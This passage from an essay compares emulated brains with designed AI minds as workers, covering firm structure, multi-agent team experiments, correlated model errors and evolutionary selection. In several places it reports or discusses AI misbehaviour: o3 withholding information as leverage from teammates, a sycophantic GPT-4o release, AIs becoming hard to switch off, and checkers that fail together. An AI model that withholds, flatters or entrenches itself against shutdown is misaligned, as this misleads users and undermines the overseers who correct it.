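If each copy of the better accountant does work worth 1,000 dollars more a year, a developer with 1,000 copies in use would need 90 years to recover the extra cost. With a million copies, it would take about a month. The developer with the most customers can therefore afford the best training, which attracts still more customers. The second-best human accountant finds plenty of work because the best one has limited hours, whereas copies of the best digital accountant can work as many hours as the hardware allows.

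The same arithmetic applies to emulations, and more strongly, because scanning a brain is so expensive. If mapping one brain costs the projected 86 billion dollars, even a million copies would each have to earn back 86,000 dollars. More than one template would remain in use if extra training brought diminishing improvements, because rivals could then offer nearly the same quality for much less.

The number of templates an economy needs also depends on how many jobs one template can learn. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects copies of about a thousand people to earn most of the wages. A person can master only a few trades in one career, so an economy of emulations would need many originals. Developers of designed minds can train one general network, called a base model, on writing from every profession and later adapt it to particular uses. A handful of base models might then do most desk work.

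Many of today's models are adaptations of the same few bases, although the market looks more varied. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, and one public leaderboard lists more than 2,000. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that two related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. The figure was 99.9% for one model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection.

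The forecast that copies of a few templates would do most of the work holds for both emulated and designed minds, as long as customers can freely choose the best worker. But the templates would probably last longer in an emulated economy, because the best available human brain does not improve from one scan to the next, whereas AI companies replace their leading models every few months.

### Patel's automated firm

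In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes what a company might look like if every worker and manager were an AI. He assumes that descendants of language models can do essentially any human job, and says he is not writing about emulations. He developed the essay with Erdil and Besiroglu, and is 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

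Patel's main example is a Google run by an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Copies of this AI replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the company's software and handle every negotiation. A central "mega-Sundar" absorbs what the copies learn and sends out smaller, specialised versions of itself. Google might spend $100 billion a year on computing for this central mind, since one good strategic decision could be worth billions. Departments or whole firms that do well are also copied. Patel sums up the advantages as copying, merging, scaling, distilling and evolving.

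Whole teams can be copied whether their members are emulated or designed. Much of a good team's value comes from what its members know about each other, and saving them all at the same moment preserves that knowledge. Companies already sell a simpler version, such as Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, which runs a group of named agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own). The agents divide up a task, coordinate on a shared message board and have a verifier check their work. Such a group reproduces a team's division of labour but lacks the knowledge its members would gain from years of working together.

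Merging is much easier with designed minds, whose copies can pool what they learn, though this has limits. Genewein and colleagues note that a record of another agent's experience may not be enough to learn how to make decisions. One reason is that the record includes the result of the choice the agent made, but not what would have happened had it chosen differently. Emulations could not pool their learning. If a law firm put a hundred copies of one emulated lawyer into a hundred different fields for a year, it would end up with a hundred different templates for future copies instead of one. A firm of emulations would therefore become more varied as its workers learned, while a firm of designed minds could stay uniform.

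To distil a model, engineers train a smaller network to reproduce a larger one's answers on many examples. The smaller network costs less to run and keeps many of the skills the examples cover. Nobody knows how to shrink an emulation this way, because it has to keep the dynamics of a whole brain. Engineers could train a small network on an emulated lawyer's answers, but the result would be a designed mind, which might replace the emulated lawyer.

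Patel also expects copies to exchange internal states instead of words, so that they almost never misunderstand each other. This is plausible for copies of one network, in which the same pattern of numbers has the same meaning. Two copies of a brain also match at first, but their synapses then change separately. Patel adds in a footnote that copies may still do better to send each other short coded messages, not necessarily in human language, because compressing a thought can turn information into insight.

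Extra computing could make an emulated chief executive think faster, or run a thousand copies that study the same decision separately and compare notes. It could not let a single human brain take in the whole company. Spending billions on the most important decisions might still make sense, but with emulations much of the money would go to running many copies of one executive.

### Firms that can copy themselves

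In his argument about evolution, Patel draws on the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asked why exceptional companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Companies differ, and competition removes many of the bad ones, so there is some selection. But improvements build up over generations only if successful companies produce others like themselves. Gwern answers that they cannot, because they consist of people, who can't be copied. Even a single company may not stay the same as it ages and its staff change.

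Imperfect copying can quickly erode a firm's advantage. Suppose a firm is 20% more productive than its rivals, and each new branch keeps 70% of the advantage of the branch that founded it. After five rounds of founding, the newest branch is only 3.4% more productive than the rivals. If each branch were an exact copy, it would keep the full 20%.

Franchise chains are a partial exception, since they already open thousands of similar restaurants by relying on a manual that covers most of what the staff need to know. Gwern's argument is stronger for a research laboratory or a design team, whose members rely on skills they could not write down. The argument depends only on workers' skills and working relationships surviving copying, so it holds for both emulations and designed minds.

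A firm staffed with copies of a successful firm's workers would still need its own customers, licences and buildings. Patel suggests that data and other intellectual property would become more valuable once anyone could get good workers. In his example, General Motors could hire or clone engineers as good as Tesla's but would still lack the millions of hours of driving data that Tesla used to train its software.

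Patel expects automated firms to be much larger than today's. He relies on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that firms exist because finding and contracting with outsiders for every task costs more than organising the work internally. If copies can coordinate inside a firm almost for free, the firm should grow. Genewein and colleagues add that an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of managers.

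But copying would also make it cheaper to buy from outsiders. A client who rents a copy of a well-known template knows what it can do, whoever owns the machine. Coase explained the size of firms by comparing the cost of organising work inside a firm with the cost of buying it outside. Copying would lower both costs, so firms could grow or shrink. Patel doesn't think one firm would necessarily take over the economy. Following Gwern, he argues that a firm's internal plans can drift from reality unless profits and losses correct them.

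### Whether copies want the same thing

Patel claims that a firm staffed by copies has no principal-agent problem, meaning that its employees don't pursue their own aims at the employer's expense. For emulations, this depends on what the original person wants. If she wants the firm to succeed, all her copies want the same outcome. But if she wants to run the firm, each copy wants the job for itself, and only one can have it. This makes them rivals from the start, even while they are still identical.

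Copies that led separate lives would have more to disagree about. A copy that spent five years in the Tokyo office would have its own friends and reputation there, and might resist an order from headquarters to close the office. An employer could look for originals with little self-interest, as the superorganism argument assumes, but would then be relying on a rare temperament as well as on copying.

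Giving copies of a language model separate tasks can cause trouble even if the model has no ambitions of this kind. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten agents running on the same model into a simulated company for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held at the start. Sending information carried no penalty, and the sender kept it too. The researchers told all the agents to cooperate and maximise the company's total revenue. Agents that followed the obvious policy of asking, sharing and submitting completed 204 tasks.

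Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that total, Claude Sonnet 4 65% and OpenAI's o3 17%. o3 could do the work, since it reached 95% when software answered every request automatically. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. About 39% of its recorded reasoning included plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. A bonus for each piece of information shared, worth a tenth of a task's value, nearly tripled its output.

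The models in the prisoner's dilemma experiments described earlier played for separate payoffs, but these agents had a common goal and some still held back. Unwillingness may not fully explain this. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 95% of requests in ordinary play and reached half of the maximum, but fell to 17% when software made the requests, perhaps because it could not cope with so many. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered requests readily, so copying a designed mind does not inevitably cause this conflict, which depends on the model and the incentives.

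Copies can sometimes coordinate without talking. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) describes teams of agents that had to settle, without negotiating, which of them would take a goal that more than one wanted. With five of seven models, the agents agreed on the first attempt in over 90% of cases, and with the best model, in 99%. But teams running on either of two Llama models did worse overall than a simple rule that used no language model.

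Even if the copies agreed with each other, they might disagree with the firm's owners. Patel concedes that automation would make this conflict worse, because AI executives would know everything about the company while shareholders knew no more than they do now. Emulated executives would have a similar advantage if they ran very fast.

### How large teams of agents perform

More workers help only if a task can be divided. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, structure and task. They gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator succeeded 63% of the time, against 35% for a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and teams whose members worked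 separately succeeded 17% of the time, against 57% for a single agent.

One of the planning tasks was to make a stone wall. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and made the wall in three steps. A team split the task into researching the recipe, checking the supplies and making the wall, and used much of its budget on messages. A team of emulations would gain just as little, since each step depends on the one before. However, the test was strict because the team had the same budget as the single agent, while an employer who adds copies usually adds computing too.

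Structure also affected how mistakes spread. The researchers estimated that errors in the work were amplified 17-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, compared with about fourfold under a central coordinator. The effect on final results was much smaller, as teams failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

Very large teams have had mixed results. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) ran over 20,000 tasks with teams of 4 to 256 agents. Average quality was 0.964 out of 1 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256, and about 45% of the agents in the largest teams chose to do nothing. The tasks were simple and graded by another language model, and scores were already too high for extra agents to improve them much. On harder tasks with 16 agents, the way the team was organised made more difference. Agents that took turns, saw the finished work of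 earlier agents and chose their own roles scored 14% higher than agents directed by a coordinator.

Many failures of agent teams come from poor organisation. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises a study by Cemri and colleagues of seven systems for running such teams, which often did little better than a single agent. Unclear roles and other design faults caused about 42% of the failures, and breakdowns between agents caused another 37%. Emulations might avoid some of these problems because they would remember how to work in an office.

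Large teams do well when a computer can check each piece of work. In September 2026, dozens of Anthropic's agents wrote the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and software verified every step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that a team of 1,000 agents with a shared database later reproduced it. The futurist Ramez Naam still doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will make AI dramatically more capable (*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, 2026). Few jobs have anything like a proof checker, so the success with Fermat's theorem is weak evidence about how a thousand copies would run a hospital.

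### Shared mistakes

Suppose 10,000 accountants each have a 1% chance of mishandling an unusual invoice. If their mistakes are independent, about 100 will get it wrong. If they are identical copies that respond in the same way, there is a 1% chance that they all get it wrong and a 99% chance that none do. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the copies can't catch them by comparing answers.

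A firm could try to protect itself by having different models check each other. If two checkers each accept a false claim with probability p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both accept it is

p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

If each checker misses 20% of false claims, two checkers with independent errors both miss 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both miss 9.8%, and a checker and its exact copy both miss 20%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured such correlations by giving 15 models the same true and false claims. When they read the models' judgments from internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with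 9.8%, and with another way of reading the activity it was slightly higher.

Larger panels don't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

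independent votes. In the main test φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, barely more often than its best member. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. By this formula, identical copies are worth one vote however many there are.

Comparing models in pairs can also make a group look safer than it is. Chen found that all 67 models failed on 5.2% of the mathematics problems, more than twice the rate a standard statistical model predicted from the pairs. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 91% for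 the best single model.

Shared errors can also harm people outside the firm. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, since even perfect employers would agree about whom to reject. But the researchers also found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

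Different people make more varied mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models on 568 questions, whereas human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. In Kohli's tests, panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, though this comparison favours people because the same people's majority vote determined which answers counted as right.

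The forecast that copies of one template share its faults holds for both emulated and designed minds. The forecast that different templates also share faults is much better supported for designed minds, because developers often train them on similar data with similar methods. Emulations of different people should vary about as much as the people themselves, unless employers all choose the same sort of person. Copies of one person would also start to make different mistakes as they gained different experience, at least where the mistakes came from ignorance rather than temperament.

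Shared faults weaken the case for using only the best template. A bank might pay for a second, slightly worse template if the two rarely failed together. Faults would be harder to fix in emulations. A developer can retrain a model once and replace every copy, but nobody knows how to edit a single bad habit out of a brain. An employer would have to teach each emulation separately, or teach an earlier saved version and copy it again. The second option would erase everything the existing copies had learned since that version was saved.

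## Whether competition would make the two kinds of mind alike

An employer who can't edit a bad habit out of an emulation can still stop renting it and rent a different one. When many employers do this, the kinds of mind that earn more or copy more become more common through selection. Some writers expect this to continue until it hardly matters whether a mind began as a scan or a training run. If they are right, a forecast that depends on humanlike motives might hold for the first emulations but fail for later ones. Others, who also argue from the fact that software can be copied, think digital minds could keep their original goals for millions of years.

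### The case for selection

Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* gives the argument in a general form. Minds that spend part of their time and money on play, art, friendship and other things people value for their own sake grow more slowly than minds that spend everything on earning more and making more copies. Because digital minds can copy themselves quickly, even a small difference in growth compounds, and the slower-growing minds end up with a shrinking share of all resources. Human pastimes may have survived so far because they show strength or skill in ways that are hard to fake, but digital minds might prove their abilities more easily, for instance by letting a trusted inspector examine them. Bostrom thought that under some conditions only a single power able to halt the competition could prevent this outcome.

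Hanson had applied similar reasoning to emulations ten years earlier. In *If Uploads Come First*, he argues that human values now evolve slowly because the world changes much faster than people can have children. Copying would let a population grow as fast as factories can build computers, and a copy inherits its original's values far more reliably than a child does. As wages fell, most people would refuse to be copied, but the few who valued life even when it was hard would keep making copies. Soon most contract lawyers, for example, might be copies of one person. Investors would speed this up by looking for people willing to be copied and lending them money to copy themselves.

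Hanson expects selection in the long run to favour emulations that earn the greatest total financial return on copies, training and leisure, so leisure survives only where it pays for itself. Emulations that copied themselves just because they liked having copies would become numerous for a while, then lose out to those who invested more carefully. Selection also favours a relaxed attitude to deletion, because an emulation that regards the end of a copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken party can take profitable risks that others refuse. The workaholics of *The Age of Em* follow from this argument, as do the docile workers Caplan proposed on Econlib.

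*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the fullest version of this argument for designed minds. Natural selection needs three conditions, named after the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, each generation resembles the last, and some variants spread faster than others. AI models meet all three, because companies build different models for different customers, new models reuse the code and data of old ones, and customers abandon the models that do worse. Imitation can produce enough resemblance without exact copying. For example, Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer, and its newer browser, Edge, now uses the technology behind Google's Chrome.

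Hendrycks goes further and expects selection to favour selfish AIs. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads an AI's information at others' expense, whatever the AI intends. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it. If a firm has one AI that is easy to switch off and another that has become part of its daily operations, it will probably keep the second.

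The step from selection to selfishness is the weaker part of the argument. People bred dogs by choosing which ones had puppies, and dogs became much friendlier to people than wolves are. Buyers of AI could have a similar effect if they can tell a helpful model from one that only seems helpful. Hendrycks doubts that they always can, and lists appearing useful as a trait that might spread alongside being useful.

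### How quickly a rare type takes over

Suppose one type of mind makes up 99% of a population and another makes up 1%, and the rarer type grows 10% faster in each copying cycle. After n cycles, the ratio of the rarer type to the commoner one is

(1/99) × 1.1ⁿ

The types are equally common when 1.1ⁿ reaches 99, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 cycles. After another 48, the original proportions are reversed. Starting out rarer delays equality surprisingly little, as a type that began as one mind in a million would reach half in about 145 cycles. A smaller growth advantage delays it much more. With the original proportions but growth only 1% faster, the rarer type would take about 460 cycles to reach half.

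With human generations of 25 years, 48 cycles would take 1,200 years. If owners replaced their digital workers every month, they would take four.

In the example, a type's advantage stays the same however common it becomes, but a rare type may do well partly because it is rare. For instance, if customers value a template because it makes different mistakes from the usual one, it loses that advantage once everyone uses it. Hendrycks cites the accuracy of mixed groups of AIs as a reason to expect variety, and that accuracy also implies that selection might stop well short of making all minds alike.

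To show that selection does not depend on biology, Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average value of any trait changes from one generation to the next. If z is the trait and w is the number of copies a mind leaves, then

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

where w̄ is the average number of copies. The first term is selection, and is positive when minds with more of the trait leave more copies. The second is the average change between a mind and its copies, weighted by how many copies each mind leaves. No copy changes type in the example above, so the second term is zero. Selection alone raises the rarer type's share by only a tenth of a percentage point in the first cycle, but by 2.4 points in the cycle after it reaches half.

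### What there is to select

The two kinds of mind would change mainly through different terms of that equation. An exact copy of an emulation has the same temperament as its original, so a population of emulations changes mostly as employers copy some people more than others. Developers of designed minds can also retrain a model towards whatever buyers want and replace every copy.

Choosing which people to scan can change emulated minds only so much. If willingness to work hard follows a bell curve, the hardest worker in a random group of 1,000 is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the hardest worker among all eight billion people is about 6.4 above it. Scanning everyone alive would therefore only double the gain from scanning a thousand. Any further change would have to come from experience or editing.

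Hanson expects some editing of emulated minds. He predicts that almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time a thousand competing people have been scanned and a thousand useful tweaks to their minds are available. He also expects employers to want trainees whose productivity varies widely, so that they can copy the best, and workers who vary as little as possible. His 1994 essay mentions cruder methods, such as the equivalent of drugs or even torture, which an experimenter could try repeatedly on the same saved mind. Hanson does not recommend them and suspects that human values are varied enough to make them unnecessary. However, he writes that identical twins who live together differ more than twins raised apart, so an emulation with a million copies might try hard to be different from the rest.

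None of this would give an emulation the temperament of an arbitrary designed mind. The two kinds would become truly alike only if engineers could extensively rebuild emulated brains. The 1994 essay warns that many of its forecasts may no longer hold once they can, or once human-level AI is available at a competitive hardware cost. By the usual definition, an emulation would also stop being an emulation if it were edited until it no longer behaved like the person scanned.

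If designed minds did the same work much more cheaply, competition could also make the population uniform by replacing emulations, without changing any of them.

### What buyers have rewarded so far

Designed minds offer some evidence of how demand shapes a disposition. In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of its model GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Early trials had suggested that users liked the new version.

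Users seem to like being agreed with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became less willing to repair the conflict, but they rated the model's answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Hendrycks made a similar prediction in 2023, that training on human approval would encourage models to tell users what they want to hear.

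But OpenAI withdrew the update, so immediate approval was not the only pressure on the company. Demand can also keep an old disposition in use. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they missed the older model's manner, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Selling to the same market has not made models alike in every respect. The language models in the economic games described earlier had converged on competitive play but still cooperated at very different rates. Buyers can easily compare models on skill, but they may not notice or care how a model treats other models. Genewein and colleagues expect cheap AI to turn today's mental work into a commodity with easily interchangeable suppliers. Suppliers would then face more pressure to compete on price and on whatever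 customers can measure, but not necessarily on anything else.

The evidence about what buyers reward applies to emulations too, since a customer who enjoys flattery may enjoy it from either kind of mind. But training can't supply that behavior as fast in emulations, because their owners could not do what OpenAI did with GPT-4o, when it changed the manner of every copy with one update and changed it back with another.

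### Whether similar workers would have similar minds

Employers pay for what a mind does. If an emulated and a designed accountant do the same work at the same cost, they earn the same, and competition doesn't favour one's inner life over the other's. In biology, many similar functions have different mechanisms. For example, octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, but the nerve fibres leave from the back of an octopus's retina and from the front of a vertebrate's, which is why only the vertebrate eye has a blind spot.

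An inner difference does affect selection if it changes the resources a mind needs. Suppose feeling bored used computing power and made a lineage grow 1% more slowly. By the earlier calculation, a boredom-free type that began as 1% of the population would make up half of it after about 460 cycles. Bostrom considered a more serious loss in his 2014 book. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to the book, he thought artificial minds might not be conscious in the long run if consciousness isn't the most effective way to earn wages. They might also outsource so much of their thinking that they became less distinct as individuals.

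The 2004 essay describes how competition could turn emulations into designed minds one part at a time. An emulation might rent a specialised program to do its arithmetic, then another for language, and eventually one to make its decisions. Each replacement would save money, but in the end nothing might remain of the person or of anyone's experience. This depends on being able to detach and replace parts of a brain, which takes far more understanding than copying the whole.

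Without such surgery, an emulated workaholic probably has much the same inner life as a human one, while a designed mind that works just as hard may have none. Their motives could also lead them to behave differently in situations unlike those they were selected in. An emulation might work hard for decades because it expects a comfortable retirement. If its employer abolished retirement, it might go on strike while a designed colleague with an identical record kept working. Years of similar work are therefore weak evidence about how the two would respond to a new law or a broken promise.

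The difference also matters morally. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two minds with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however each came to exist. Competition might produce similar functions without producing similar experience. Bostrom and Shulman also think accurate emulations would be conscious. They warn that one unusually compliant person could be copied into an enormous exploited underclass to meet demand for such workers, and each copy's consent would not be enough to protect it.

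### Goals that last

In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) also start from copying, but argue that early differences could become permanent. They conclude that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions.

Human institutions drift because people die, forget and reinterpret what their founders wanted. Software can avoid the first two problems because its owner can keep several copies and correct damage by majority vote. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between yearly checks, independently of the others. With three copies, a bit is lost only if at least two of them flip, which has a probability of about

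3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

An emulation that fills a petabyte has 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so about 24,000 bits would still go wrong each year. With seven copies, an error would go uncorrected only if the same bit flipped in at least four of them, and the owner could expect that to happen once in about 3.6 million years. The smaller file of a designed mind would be even easier to protect.

Preserving a file is easier than preserving the goals of a mind that is running and learning. The goals of a person or a language model seem to be spread through the same connections that store everything else, so learning could alter them. If goals were stored separately, engineers could protect them while letting the rest of the mind change. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that the institution could regularly reload the original AI to check whether its successors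 still held to their goals, as though the framers of the US Constitution could return to settle disputes about it. An emulated founder could be reloaded for the same purpose.

This might fail if the world had changed so much that the original no longer understood what it was judging. The case for lasting goals was also fairly informal for some time. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky called his own earlier version "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it was backed only by informal notes by Riedel, not an in-depth technical report. *AGI and lock-in* gave a much fuller argument about what is feasible, but it doesn't show that anyone will build such an institution, or that the institution would survive competition from others that devoted no resources to preserving old values.

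### When each argument holds

Reliable preservation makes the second term of the Price equation zero because copies never change. Selection can still change the population through the first term if minds differ and some grow faster. Exact copying even helps selection, because a successful variant keeps its advantage as it spreads. Error correction can preserve a losing type perfectly in an archive while its share of the running population falls towards zero, so to keep a population's values fixed, someone must also prevent rival variants from growing.

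Selection is therefore likely to prevail where many owners compete, customers can switch, and minds that fall behind lose their hardware. Goals are more likely to last where one institution controls the hardware, or where property rights let a group live on its wealth without having to outgrow others. Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and lock-in*, described in 2010 how competition might produce groups united enough to coordinate worldwide. Selection could therefore operate for a time and then stop, leaving in place whichever values were ahead.

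A goal can survive competition if the mind that holds it can wait to pursue it. Suppose one lineage ultimately wants to build cathedrals and another wants to restore forests. If both reinvest everything they earn, they will behave alike and grow at the same rate, so selection will favour neither. If the first lineage instead spends enough on cathedrals each cycle to grow 1% more slowly than the second, it could fall from 99% of the population to half in about 460 cycles. Hanson's long-run selection therefore favours patient minds but does not determine what they are saving for. Bostrom and Shulman are more worried about the short run, in which whatever copies itself fastest could override the values of existing governments and voters before patience became an advantage.

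An early start could also make differences last without any plan to preserve them. In a 1994 essay, Hanson suggests that if scanning is expensive, or if even the earliest emulations run very fast, the first few people scanned could gain so much experience that latecomers never catch up. Billions of copies of a few dozen people might then hold almost every job. The longer scanning is delayed while computers improve, the greater that advantage becomes. But the delay also gives designed minds more time to take the jobs first, which would make the scanned people the latecomers.
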